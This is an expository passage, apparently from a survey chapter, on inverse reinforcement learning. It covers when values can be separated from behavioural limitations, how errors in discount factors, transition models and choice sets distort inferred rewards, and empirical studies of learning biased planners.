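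On this model, Joe may still have stable views about what is healthy and what is delicious, while the display affects only how he weighs them. An observer might then recover his values even though he has no stable preference between cake and fruit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think IRL could in principle be extended to infer such values, but that decisions alone may carry too little information. They suggest drawing on what language models have learned from human text about the meaning of words like "helpful".

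Their main proposal is that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Most alignment methods, including IRL, instead try to make a system satisfy somebody's preferences. A reward function would still be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. It would be a poor guide to someone's life as a whole, because their preferences change, conflict and have gaps.

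An assistant that had to maximise Joe's reward function would need to settle whether he prefers cake or fruit. A good assistant could instead ask him, or remind him of a resolution he had made and leave the choice to him. People who disagree about values will also disagree about what a good assistant should do, though they may find it easier to agree on a role than on what makes a life go well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that being helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped, so the assistant would still have to infer what Joe was trying to do, often from imperfect behaviour.

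## How far a small error in the behavioural model distorts the result

Suppose a reward function can describe Joe's values, and psychologists have given an observer a good model of how he decides. The model will still be slightly wrong. For example, nobody knows Joe's discount factor to two decimal places, and published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. If small errors in the behavioural model cause only small errors in the inferred values, better psychology will steadily make IRL more trustworthy. Otherwise, the inferred values could be badly wrong even with an excellent model.

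Two groups have studied this mathematically and reached conclusions that sound opposed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even a slight mistake in the behavioural model can leave the inferred values badly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identify conditions under which the error in the inferred values shrinks along with the error in the model, and think these conditions often hold.

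### When two reward functions are close

To compare errors, we need a way to measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't work. If we multiply the gym-goer's rewards of −1, −16 and 30 by 100, the numbers change greatly but every policy keeps its rank. If we instead divide the rewards by 1,000, reversing their signs then barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking of all policies.

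Skalse and Abate use a measure called the STARC distance, which depends only on how the two reward functions rank policies:

1. For each reward function, consider all the others that differ from it only by potential shaping or by a redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes. Keep the one whose squared values have the smallest sum.
2. Rescale it to a length of 1, so that doubling every reward makes no difference.
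3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The gym-goer who hates exercise and the one who loves it are at distance 0 as long as γ is 0.7. Every reward function that ranks some policies above others is at distance 0.5 from one that gives all policies the same value. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as roughly the distance between two unrelated reward functions, though their formula gives a distance of about 0.71 for reward functions at right angles to each other. A distance of 0.5 is still a large error.

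This distance is useful because it tracks the harm an error can do. In a given environment, the worst-case regret from following the inferred reward function lies between two constant multiples of the distance. Any other measure that bounds regret in this way agrees with this one up to constant factors.

A behavioural model can be called robust to an error if every reward function that fits the behaviour under the model is within a chosen distance of the true one.

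### Errors that do little harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, earlier studied an all-or-nothing version of the question, requiring the inferred reward function to rank every policy exactly as the true one does. The Boltzmann-rational model meets this requirement if its only error is in β, the parameter that sets how closely choices follow the Q-values.

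Halving β has the same effect on choices as halving every reward. An observer who thinks the gym-goer's β is 0.4 when it is 0.8 will therefore infer rewards twice their true size, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Errors in the entropy weight of the maximum causal entropy model leave the ranking unchanged for the same reason. Any other kind of error in either model can change the ranking.

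A weaker test requires only that the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. In their fuller 2026 treatment in *Artificial Intelligence*, Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann-rational model passes this test whenever the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action more often than any other. The mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. This result is useful to an observer who only wants to help someone do what they already usually do, in the same environment. It doesn't cover agents whose most common action is a mistake, such as a naive planner who usually gives in to temptation.

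The model of an optimal agent isn't robust to any error under either test. It leaves too much open even when it is correct.

### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

Errors in the discount factor are more serious. Suppose a commuter can go straight to work, for a reward of 1, or stop at a café on the way. Reaching the café gives a reward of 0, and going on to work from there gives a reward of 1.98. Her discount factor is 0.91, so stopping is worth 0.91 × 1.98 = 1.80 to her.

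An observer knows her β and the reward for going straight to work, but thinks her discount factor is 0.90. After watching her for years, the observer correctly concludes that stopping is worth 0.80 more to her than going straight. The table gives three reward functions that fit this difference exactly when the discount factor is 0.90.

| Candidate | Reaching the café | Café to work | Value of stopping at 0.90 | Value of stopping at 0.91 |
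|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Potential of 1,000 at the café | 900 | −998 | 1.80 | −8.18 |
| Potential of −1,000 at the café | −900 | 1,002 | 1.80 | 11.82 |

In the second row, shaping adds 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 for reaching the café and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. Viewed from home, the subtraction comes one step later, so a discount factor of 0.90 reduces it to 900 and the two changes cancel. A discount factor of 0.91 reduces it only to 910, leaving a difference of −10, which outweighs the true rewards because they are near 1. An assistant that acted on the second candidate using her real discount factor would keep her away from a café she likes.

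The residue is the potential multiplied by the error in the discount factor. Cutting the error to 0.0001 would reduce the residue to 0.1, but a potential of 100,000 would bring it back to 10. Skalse and Abate prove that if potential shaping doesn't affect a model's predictions, which is true of all three standard models, any error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The only exceptions are environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

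An algorithm could avoid the second and third rows by preferring small rewards. That would work for this commuter, but it wouldn't restore the guarantee. Whenever the observer's discount factor differs from the true one, there are pairs of people who share the true discount factor and behave identically, but whose reward functions are opposites when measured at the observer's. Whatever rule the algorithm uses to choose between candidates, it has to give the same answer for both people. Because their reward functions are at distance 1 from each other, that answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

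A small error in the behavioural model may not mislead us about any real person. Rewards of 900 and −998 for a cup of coffee are absurd, although any investment involves a cost now and a benefit later that partly cancel. In the gym example, a potential of 30 separates the person who hates exercise from the one who loves it. Misjudging the discount factor by 0.01 therefore changes the relative value of the workout by 0.3, which hardly matters when the workout is worth 5. The same error would matter more for someone deciding whether to spend ten years training as a surgeon, if the costs and benefits were both huge and the decision was close.

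### Mistakes about what actions do

The same thing happens if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities. Suppose the observer believes that an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Under that belief, adding 1,000 to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second leaves the average reward unchanged, so no behaviour could reveal the difference. If the probability of the first outcome is really 51%, the two changes raise the average by 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20.

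Skalse and Abate give an example in which the error reverses the agent's inferred values. An agent moves around a grid whose floor is slippery, so an attempt to go right takes it right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moving left are the negatives of these, the agent heads right under both reward functions. On a floor that isn't slippery, the agent still heads right under the first reward function but heads left under the second.

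They prove that any error in the transition probabilities, even for a single action in a single state, rules out a guarantee below 0.5. An observer makes this error whenever they assume that a person with false beliefs, such as the gym-goer who underrates workouts, knows the true probabilities.

This theorem requires that the reward can differ between possible outcomes of the same action. It no longer applies if the observer can assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, because no reward can then be redistributed among outcomes. Similarly, assuming that only one transition carries any reward would rule out shaping. But Skalse and Abate warn that such restrictions help only if the true reward function satisfies them. Even then, an observer using the Boltzmann-rational model with wrong probabilities will recover the exact ranking of policies only if the error has the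 same effect on behaviour as a change in β.

### People who are nearly indifferent

In their broadest negative theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model is robust to arbitrary small changes in the policy. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the rewards causes only a small change in the policy, as is true of the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. However small the changes to the policy, a continuous model can't guarantee any bound below 1 on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions, which could be exact opposites.

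People who barely care which option they get behave almost the same whichever one they prefer. With a β of 1, someone who values one option 0.01 more than the other will choose it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference will choose it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the model's predicted choice rate could therefore lead us to mistake one preference for the other. Limited data could cause the same mistake even with a correct model, because chance alone typically shifts the observed share by about 1.6 percentage points over 1,000 choices.

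Skalse and Abate agree that this isn't very worrying by itself, since we rarely need to know the values of people whose preferences are very weak. But they found that requiring the rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards can cancel out and leave someone nearly indifferent. In the commuter example, rewards of 900 and −998 produce a difference of less than 1 between the two options. The theorem doesn't apply when an observer can assume that the person has clear preferences about the recorded choices, which is often reasonable.

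### A bound that shrinks with the error

Hong and colleagues describe the problem differently. They assume the reward function has a known form with unknown parameters θ, such as how much a goal is worth. The observer chooses the values of θ that make the observed behaviour most probable under the behavioural model. They measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between these values and the true ones.

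The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error in the behavioural model as the average amount by which the model's log-probabilities for the person's actions fall short of the true log-probabilities. If a person buys a gym membership on 88% of visits and the model predicts 90%, the divergence is about 0.002.

Their first result is as negative as any in Skalse and Abate. When actions can vary continuously, for any set of observations and any assumed model, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like but whose values the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible.

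In one illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring high numbers if θ is near 1 and low ones if θ is near 0. This person's θ is near 0, but a bias makes them hugely overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The observer sees them choose 1 once and wrongly infers that θ is near 1. If the interval is only a trillionth wide, the person will choose a number in it less than once in a thousand times, even if the bias makes those numbers a billion times likelier. The person's policy is therefore almost identical to the one the model predicts for θ near 0.

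Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because it requires a bias at exactly the points in the data. To exclude such cases, they use a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if we plot the log-probability of any action against θ, the graph must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount *c*. An action that becomes less likely as θ rises therefore can't become more likely again as θ rises further. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't make them switch to vanilla.

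Under this condition they prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence of the model from the person's behaviour.

The divergence here is an average over the states the person visits, calculated with the true reward function. With plenty of data, the inferred θ fits the behaviour at least as well as the true θ does. The true θ's fit is worse than a perfect fit by exactly the divergence, so the inferred θ can fit better than the true one by at most that amount. Since the curve bends by at least *c*, any θ far from the best-fitting one would fit much worse, so the true θ must be close to it, which gives the bound.

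If *c* is 1 and the divergence is 0.002, the typical error in θ is at most about 0.06. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the maximum typical error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

For specific biases, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or in the transition probabilities. These bounds are loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound only guarantees that the divergence is at most 4.4. A divergence of 4.4 is nearly as bad as giving a 1% probability to something the person always does. The result is still useful because it guarantees that the divergence goes to zero as the estimated discount factor approaches the true one, but it doesn't show that an error of 0.01 is small enough.

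Log-concavity can fail in very simple environments. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the agent go up has to choose between two separate ranges, and a slight error in the model could lead them to the wrong one.

### Grids, a lunar lander and ten players

Hong and colleagues ran experiments to see whether small modelling errors led to large errors in the inferred reward, because they couldn't tell from the theory how often log-concavity holds.

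In the first set of experiments, simulated agents crossed small grids that contained lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer resting place worth 1. Their moves went astray 30% of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too boldly, while others were short-sighted and settled for the resting place too readily. The observer assumed that they had neither bias and tried to infer what the goal was worth. As the biases grew stronger, the error in the inferred value rose gradually. In one of the three grids, it rose faster than in the others for the same misjudgement of risk, but so did the divergence between the agents' behaviour and the behaviour the observer expected. How far a bias changed behaviour therefore predicted the error better than the size of the bias did.

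The second set used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was from how the agent flew. Some simulated agents misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning to play. Again, the observer's errors grew gradually as its model of the agent became less accurate.

For the third set, ten people played the game. They tended not to allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach a distant pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then gave the observer a series of behavioural models that mixed this policy with a nearly optimal one in varying proportions. The observer located the pad more accurately when the model contained more of the human policy.

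This is encouraging because nobody designed the players' mistakes. However, the observer was interpreting the cloned policy, not the players themselves, and the best model in the series was that same policy. The models also improved by moving in a straight line towards the truth, which psychologists can't count on doing when they correct one bias but miss another. In every experiment, the observer knew everything about the reward except one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a pad.

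### Why both results can be true

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How wrong could a reward function that fits the behaviour be? | How wrong is the best-fitting reward function on average? |
| Measure of error | How differently two reward functions rank policies | Squared difference between their parameters |
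| Reward functions that fit equally well | Many | One |

The last row makes the most difference. In the commuter example, raising the potential from 0 to 1,000 does not change the probability of any action under the observer's model. The graph of log-probability against the potential is flat, so *c* is 0 and strong log-concavity fails. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which rules out potential shaping, and the pessimistic theorem about the discount factor depends on potential shaping.

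The size of the error also depends on the distance used to measure it. If we divide all the commuter's rewards by 1,000, the residue of 10 becomes 0.01. The difference between parameters is then tiny, but the error in the ranking of policies is as large as before, because the rewards that determine her choice have also shrunk to about 0.001.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues, arguing that two reward functions can be close in their parameters and still recommend opposite behaviour, and that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward function. They also call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

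Hong and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They assumed a unique reward function because they considered ambiguity a separate issue from error in the behavioural model, and suggested that later work should treat both together and use a better measure of distance between reward functions. They didn't try to bound the loss from acting on the inferred reward because a new environment can magnify a small disagreement between two reward functions by any amount. They also warned that relying on their bound when log-concavity doesn't hold could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without the user knowing it. They were still optimistic because the catastrophic cases they could construct were contrived and none appeared in their experiments.

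Skalse and Abate reply to the objection that worst cases are contrived by noting that their result for the discount factor doesn't depend on one strange reward function. For every true reward function, there is another that the observer can't distinguish from it and that ranks policies very differently at another discount factor. It therefore doesn't help to exclude strange reward functions only from the people being observed, or only from what the algorithm can infer. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding them from both can help, because some of the negative results no longer apply if the true reward function belongs to a limited family and the algorithm considers only that family.

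In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the possible reward functions differ only in the value of a goal. No two of them are related by shaping, so a small error in the discount factor is not amplified. The same is true of the simulations by Chan and colleagues, in which an approximately right model of a bias did fairly well at choosing among 64 reward functions. These optimistic results therefore seem a good guide when an observer already knows the form of someone's reward function and needs to fill in a few numbers, but they offer little reassurance when the observer doesn't know the form. Restricting the search to a limited family of reward functions is then another assumption, and the behaviour may fit just as well if that assumption is wrong.

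### Options the person never had

An observer who correctly models how a person chooses can also misjudge their values by mistaking which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper didn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

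Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids where an agent has to reach a goal and may cross lava on the way. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from their own list of options, and a robot interpreted the demonstration using a different list. The researchers measured the robot's regret relative to a robot that had the right list. Each average in the table comes from 24 trials, and reaching the goal was worth 2.

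| Was the best route on the person's list? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes extra options | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. The regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would demonstrate the same route from either of two lists, a robot that confuses the first list with the second loses exactly as much as it would gain from the opposite confusion. When the two confusions are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. A negative regret means the wrong list happened to make the robot more confident in the right values.

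The last row is very different, with a regret of nearly 25 in the worst trial. In one example, the person has only two routes to choose from, both long and full of lava, and demonstrates the slightly less bad one. The robot uses the correct formula for how the person chooses, but it assumes they could have taken several shorter routes with less lava, and it leaves out the even worse route they rejected. The person therefore seems to have chosen the longest route with the most lava, so the robot infers that they like long routes and lava, when they actually dislike both.

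Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because people take "goal" to mean the end. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That extra option led to a regret of 0.67.

They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that people have many options. This makes the disastrous result in the last row less likely, because a long list will probably include whatever the person rejected. But the robot misjudged the shopper by assuming too many options. In their simulations, that mistake did far less harm on average than the opposite mistake, though they drew most of the lists at random, and real people overlook things in more systematic ways.

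### Why good predictions are not enough

An observer can't count on catching all of these errors by checking predictions, because a wrong reward function can make up for a wrong behavioural model. Hong and colleagues prove a bound that ties the error in the inferred reward to how well the behavioural model predicts when it has the true reward function. The observer doesn't know that function, so they can only check how well the model predicts with the reward function they have inferred.

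Suppose a student finds flashcards tedious but revises with them on 200 evenings in a row to pass a medical school entrance exam. One observer thinks she enjoys flashcards, and gives a 99% probability to her revising each evening but only 5% to her turning up for the exam. Another observer correctly thinks she wants to become a doctor but slightly underestimates her self-discipline, and gives a 97% probability to her revising each evening and 97% to her turning up for the exam.

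The first observer's probability for everything she did is 0.99²⁰⁰ × 0.05, or about 0.7%. The second observer's is 0.97²⁰¹, or about 0.2%. The first observer is wrong about her values but gives her behaviour three times the probability, because a two-point error repeated on 200 evenings lowers the probability more than one large error about the exam. The longer a plan takes to produce its result, the smaller the modelling error needed to make the wrong values fit better. More data of the same kind would make this worse. If she repeated the whole pattern for five exams, the odds in favour of the wrong values would exceed 200 to one.

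If the medical school offered her a place without an exam, the first observer would expect her to carry on with the flashcards, and the second would expect her to stop. Testing predictions that depend on what she wants, as these do, is more informative than measuring average accuracy. This test works for the student because her values and her habits would lead to different behaviour without the exam. It doesn't help with a smoker who would carry on smoking even if an effective treatment were available, because his behaviour would still fit more than one account of what he values.

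## Whether more observation can separate values from limitations

Two explanations of the student's revision fit the same 200 evenings of flashcards, and dropping the exam could separate them. Researchers have proposed several kinds of extra evidence that might separate values from limitations more generally. Each requires its own assumption, and only some of these assumptions can be checked.

### Counting the unknowns

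Rawat and Rust compare the |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers in a policy, for |S| states and |A| actions, with how many an observer would like to know. By their count, the agent's discount factor, rewards and beliefs come to

1 + |S| × (|A| − 1) + |S|² × |A|.

With 10 states and 2 actions, behaviour supplies 10 numbers, but there are 211 unknowns. One is the discount factor. Another 10 are rewards, assuming that the observer already knows the reward for one action in each state. The other 200 are the agent's beliefs about how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

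The total includes slightly too many beliefs, because the probabilities for each action must sum to 1, so only 180 of the 200 can vary freely. It includes slightly too few rewards if the observer has no anchor, because there are then 20 to find. With or without these corrections, the unknowns outnumber the data by about 20 to one. The count also assumes that the agent plans perfectly given its beliefs. If the agent looks two steps ahead or follows a rule of thumb, there are more unknowns.

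Watching for longer makes the 10 numbers more precise but doesn't add new ones. Economists usually get a unique answer by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the observer can measure, and by fixing the discount factor in advance. That leaves 10 rewards to estimate from 10 numbers, so no data are left over for checking the assumptions. Some newer algorithms never estimate the transition probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that these still assume that people's beliefs are right.

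### Watching the same person in several environments

A second environment supplies another 10 numbers. It adds no unknowns if the person's rewards stay the same and the person knows how the new environment works.

In the gym example, one environment couldn't separate the person who hates exercise from the one who loves it. Write *w* for the reward of the workout and *b* for the reward of the benefits. The person exercises on 98% of visits to the gym floor, so with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.7 the observer knows only that w + 0.7b = 5. Now suppose the person starts taking a medicine that halves the chance of a workout bringing any benefits, and knows this. If the person then exercises on only about 1% of visits, the Q-value of exercising has fallen to −5.5, and the observer has two equations:

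w + 0.7b = 5

w + 0.35b = −5.5

Subtracting one from the other gives b = 30, so w = −16, which means this person hates exercise. The one who loves it would have carried on at 98%.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this for agents that follow the maximum causal entropy model. Behaviour in a single environment leaves one number per state undetermined. Observing behaviour with the same rewards under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards except for a constant added to all of them. The observer must know the transition probabilities, the discount factors and how noisy the agent is. Rawat and Rust cite later work that also identifies the discount factors by observing experts with different planning horizons.

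A second environment helps only if it changes how *w* and *b* combine. If card payments at the front desk began failing one time in ten, the observer still couldn't separate *w* from *b*, because both equations would contain w + 0.7b. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to two or three experts who share a reward function. According to Rawat and Rust, it also gives a condition under which a learned reward will carry over to new environments even though the observer hasn't fully identified it.

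Environments that differ only slightly are not much use with limited data. If the medicine lowered the chance of benefits from 100% to 98%, an error of 0.1 in the estimated change in Q-value would shift the inferred benefits by about 7. With the stronger medicine, the same error would shift them by 0.3. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that, with finite data, the error in the inferred reward depends on how much the environments differ.

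An experimenter who can choose the agent's environments can look for ones that reveal more about its reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats each observation as an experiment that shrinks the set of reward functions consistent with the agent's behaviour. When only certain environments are available, nobody can learn more than they would by trying all of them, and the practical problem is to learn nearly as much in few experiments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity. It aims to find a reward that works on new tasks, whereas earlier work with several environments mostly aimed to imitate good behaviour in those same environments.

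All of this assumes that the observer has the right behavioural model. Suppose the person who hates exercise hasn't read the medicine's leaflet and keeps exercising on 98% of visits. The second equation becomes w + 0.35b = 5, so the observer concludes that b = 0 and w = 5, and that the person loves exercise. Someone who never looks ahead would also exercise just as often after taking the medicine. That person must enjoy the workout, but the benefits could be worth anything to them.

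More environments make the behavioural model easier to test. With 10 states and 2 actions, two environments supply 20 numbers, and the rewards account for 19 of them, setting aside the constant. That leaves one number to check the model against, and a third environment raises this to 11. If no reward function fits the behaviour in all three, the model is wrong. Economists run a practical version of this test. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

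Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that observing people on more tasks cannot rule out the wrong model in which they act against their own values, even if they plan in the same way every time.

### Watching someone who is still learning

Lapses and biases can reveal values, so a beginner's mistakes might too. Somebody new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and ideally a recommendation system would infer that preference before the person discovers it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out what an observer can learn from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

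Their weaker assumption is that the viewer's average regret, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which genre is best simply by guessing the one the viewer watched last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this guess is at most the viewer's total regret plus 1.

The observer can't learn much else. Suppose there are four genres and the viewer watches nothing but thrillers. The viewer has no regret whether thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, or all four genres are worth ¼. The straight-line distance between these two reward functions is about 0.87, so any estimate is at least 0.43 away from one of them, however many thrillers the observer records. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no algorithm can guarantee that the error in its estimate of the full reward function will shrink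 with more observation.

Their stronger assumption is that the viewer's choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β. This viewer never settles completely on one genre. The observer can calculate each genre's share of the choices so far and convert the shares into rewards by taking logarithms. If β is 1 and the viewer chooses thrillers twice as often as comedies, the reward for thrillers is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The early choices distort the shares, but their influence fades. If the viewer's total error grows with the square root of the number of films, the guaranteed upper bound on the observer's average error shrinks at roughly the same rate as the viewer's average error, so 100 times as many films cut the bound to about a tenth.

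The guarantee gets weaker when the viewer rarely chooses one of the options, because the error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest choice share. In problems with several states, the method recovers differences between Q-values, not the rewards behind them, so the ambiguity of potential shaping remains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues only conjecture that some algorithm can guarantee an equally good match to the viewer's eventual choice probabilities.

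The observer learns the full reward function from the variety that remains in the viewer's choices after the viewer has finished learning. The beginner's mistakes don't help, and the effects of learning have to average out. An observer can check whether a viewer's choices have become stable, but stable choices can still rest on mistaken beliefs. A viewer who saw one dull documentary at fifteen and has avoided them ever since may have stable habits and be wrong about documentaries. The theorem excludes this viewer by assuming that the viewer's estimates approach the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture bounded rationality, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to know its Q-values exactly.

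### Practising on tasks with a known goal

Even when a person's goal is known, their behaviour may not be enough to identify their limitations. The researchers who inferred tennis players' beliefs also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take, because the possible beliefs still outnumbered the data.

Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn how a person plans from examples, without being given a list of possible biases. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

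The algorithm represents the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the calculation of Q-values from rewards. Its adjustable weights let it also imitate biased planning. Once the network has learned how an agent plans, the algorithm can hold its weights fixed and adjust a guessed reward function until the network's output matches the agent's behaviour.

They compared two ways to train it:

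- **With known rewards.** The network learns from 7,000 tasks in which the algorithm sees both the agent's policy and its reward function. The algorithm then infers the rewards in 1,000 further tasks.
- **Without known rewards.** The network first learns to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal agents. The algorithm then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies of the biased agent. This assumes that the agent is close to optimal.

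The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and the agent's moves sometimes went astray. The six simulated agents were an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident agent that underestimated the risk of going astray, and an underconfident agent that overestimated it. Each also had a noisy version that chose its actions Boltzmann-rationally, making 12 agents in all. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

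| Agents | Network trained to assume optimality | Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | Planner learned with known rewards | Planner learned without known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 87% | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| Six with noise | 47% | 85% | 92% | 86% |
| All twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption. But an observer who knew only whether an agent was noisy, and picked the matching standard model, would also have averaged about 86%. Without known rewards, the algorithm therefore gained little beyond the ability to tell noisy agents from the rest. With known rewards, it earned almost 99% of the possible reward for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, compared with about 76% both for learning without known rewards and for assuming Boltzmann rationality. For the overconfident agents, though, the algorithm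 did worse with known rewards than without them. Shah and colleagues think this is because the version with known rewards didn't start by assuming that the agent was nearly optimal.

The network limited the results. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation of optimal planning, they earned 98% of the possible reward from watching the optimal agent, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners. They conclude that the loss from using the network is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their detailed results support this for the agents without noise, where the exact calculation averaged 96% even though it wrongly assumed that five of the six planned optimally. But for the noisy agents it averaged 48%, far below the learned planners.

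Shah and colleagues also tried the algorithm without known rewards and without the initial training on optimal agents, so it had no information about the sign of the rewards. They then tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The table gives the results for the optimal agent.

| Method | Possible reward earned | Moves predicted in new grids |
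|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, trained first on optimal agents | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no initial training | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The methods' ranking by how well they predicted the agent's moves was the exact reverse of their ranking by how well they learned its values. The method that learned almost nothing about the agent's values predicted its moves best, even in changed surroundings. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, which makes it hard to predict every move but doesn't explain the reversal. The result shows that the problem described by the impossibility theorem occurs in an ordinary neural network. An observer therefore can't rely on prediction in new environments, usually a demanding test, to show that a learned planner and reward are correct.

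In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do without a model of the planner. They train a network on pairs of behaviour and reward to map behaviour directly to reward, as an image classifier maps pictures to labels. The behaviour needn't be an attempt to earn the reward, and could be a gesture instead. Their method comes close to the best possible score on the benchmark Shah and colleagues used, and it also works on simulated robot-arm tasks. They prove that with enough data it makes the best guess the behaviour allows.

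The best guess can still be wrong about everybody. If half the people in the training data hate exercise and the other half love it, but all of them behave the same way, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict a workout reward of −5.5, halfway between the two groups' true rewards of −16 and 5.

Better networks may therefore remove the practical obstacle that Shah and colleagues found, but both methods need the tasks with known rewards to resemble those with unknown rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues require the same kind of behaviour in training and in use. Shah and colleagues call their own version of the assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. An observer can partly test the assumption by learning a planner from some tasks with known rewards and checking it on other such tasks. This can show whether a person's limitations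 carry over from chess to draughts, but not whether they carry over to choosing a career, because nobody has a record of the true reward there. Somebody also has to decide what the reward is in the known tasks, which is a normative assumption.

### Measuring how noisy a person is

Learning a whole planner takes thousands of examples, far more than estimating the single number β in the Boltzmann-rational model. Researchers often leave β at 1 or pick a convenient value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked how much better an observer would learn rewards by measuring β instead.

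In their simulations, they gave an agent four known reward functions and collected five responses for each. They chose the β that made those 20 responses most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five new responses. For very noisy agents, inferences with the fitted β were much better than with the default of 1, and nearly as good as with the true β.

With unlimited data, an error in β only rescales the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues' observer can't rescale freely because it has only five responses and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate reward functions. Overestimating β is then worse than underestimating it. If a person mistakenly picks the worse of two paths whose values differ by 1, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 27% when the observer assumes β is 1, but 0.005% when it assumes β is 10. At the higher β, a single mistake nearly rules out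 the true reward function. Underestimating β makes the observer slower to reach a conclusion, but if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. Ghosal and colleagues recommend using a low estimate when in doubt.

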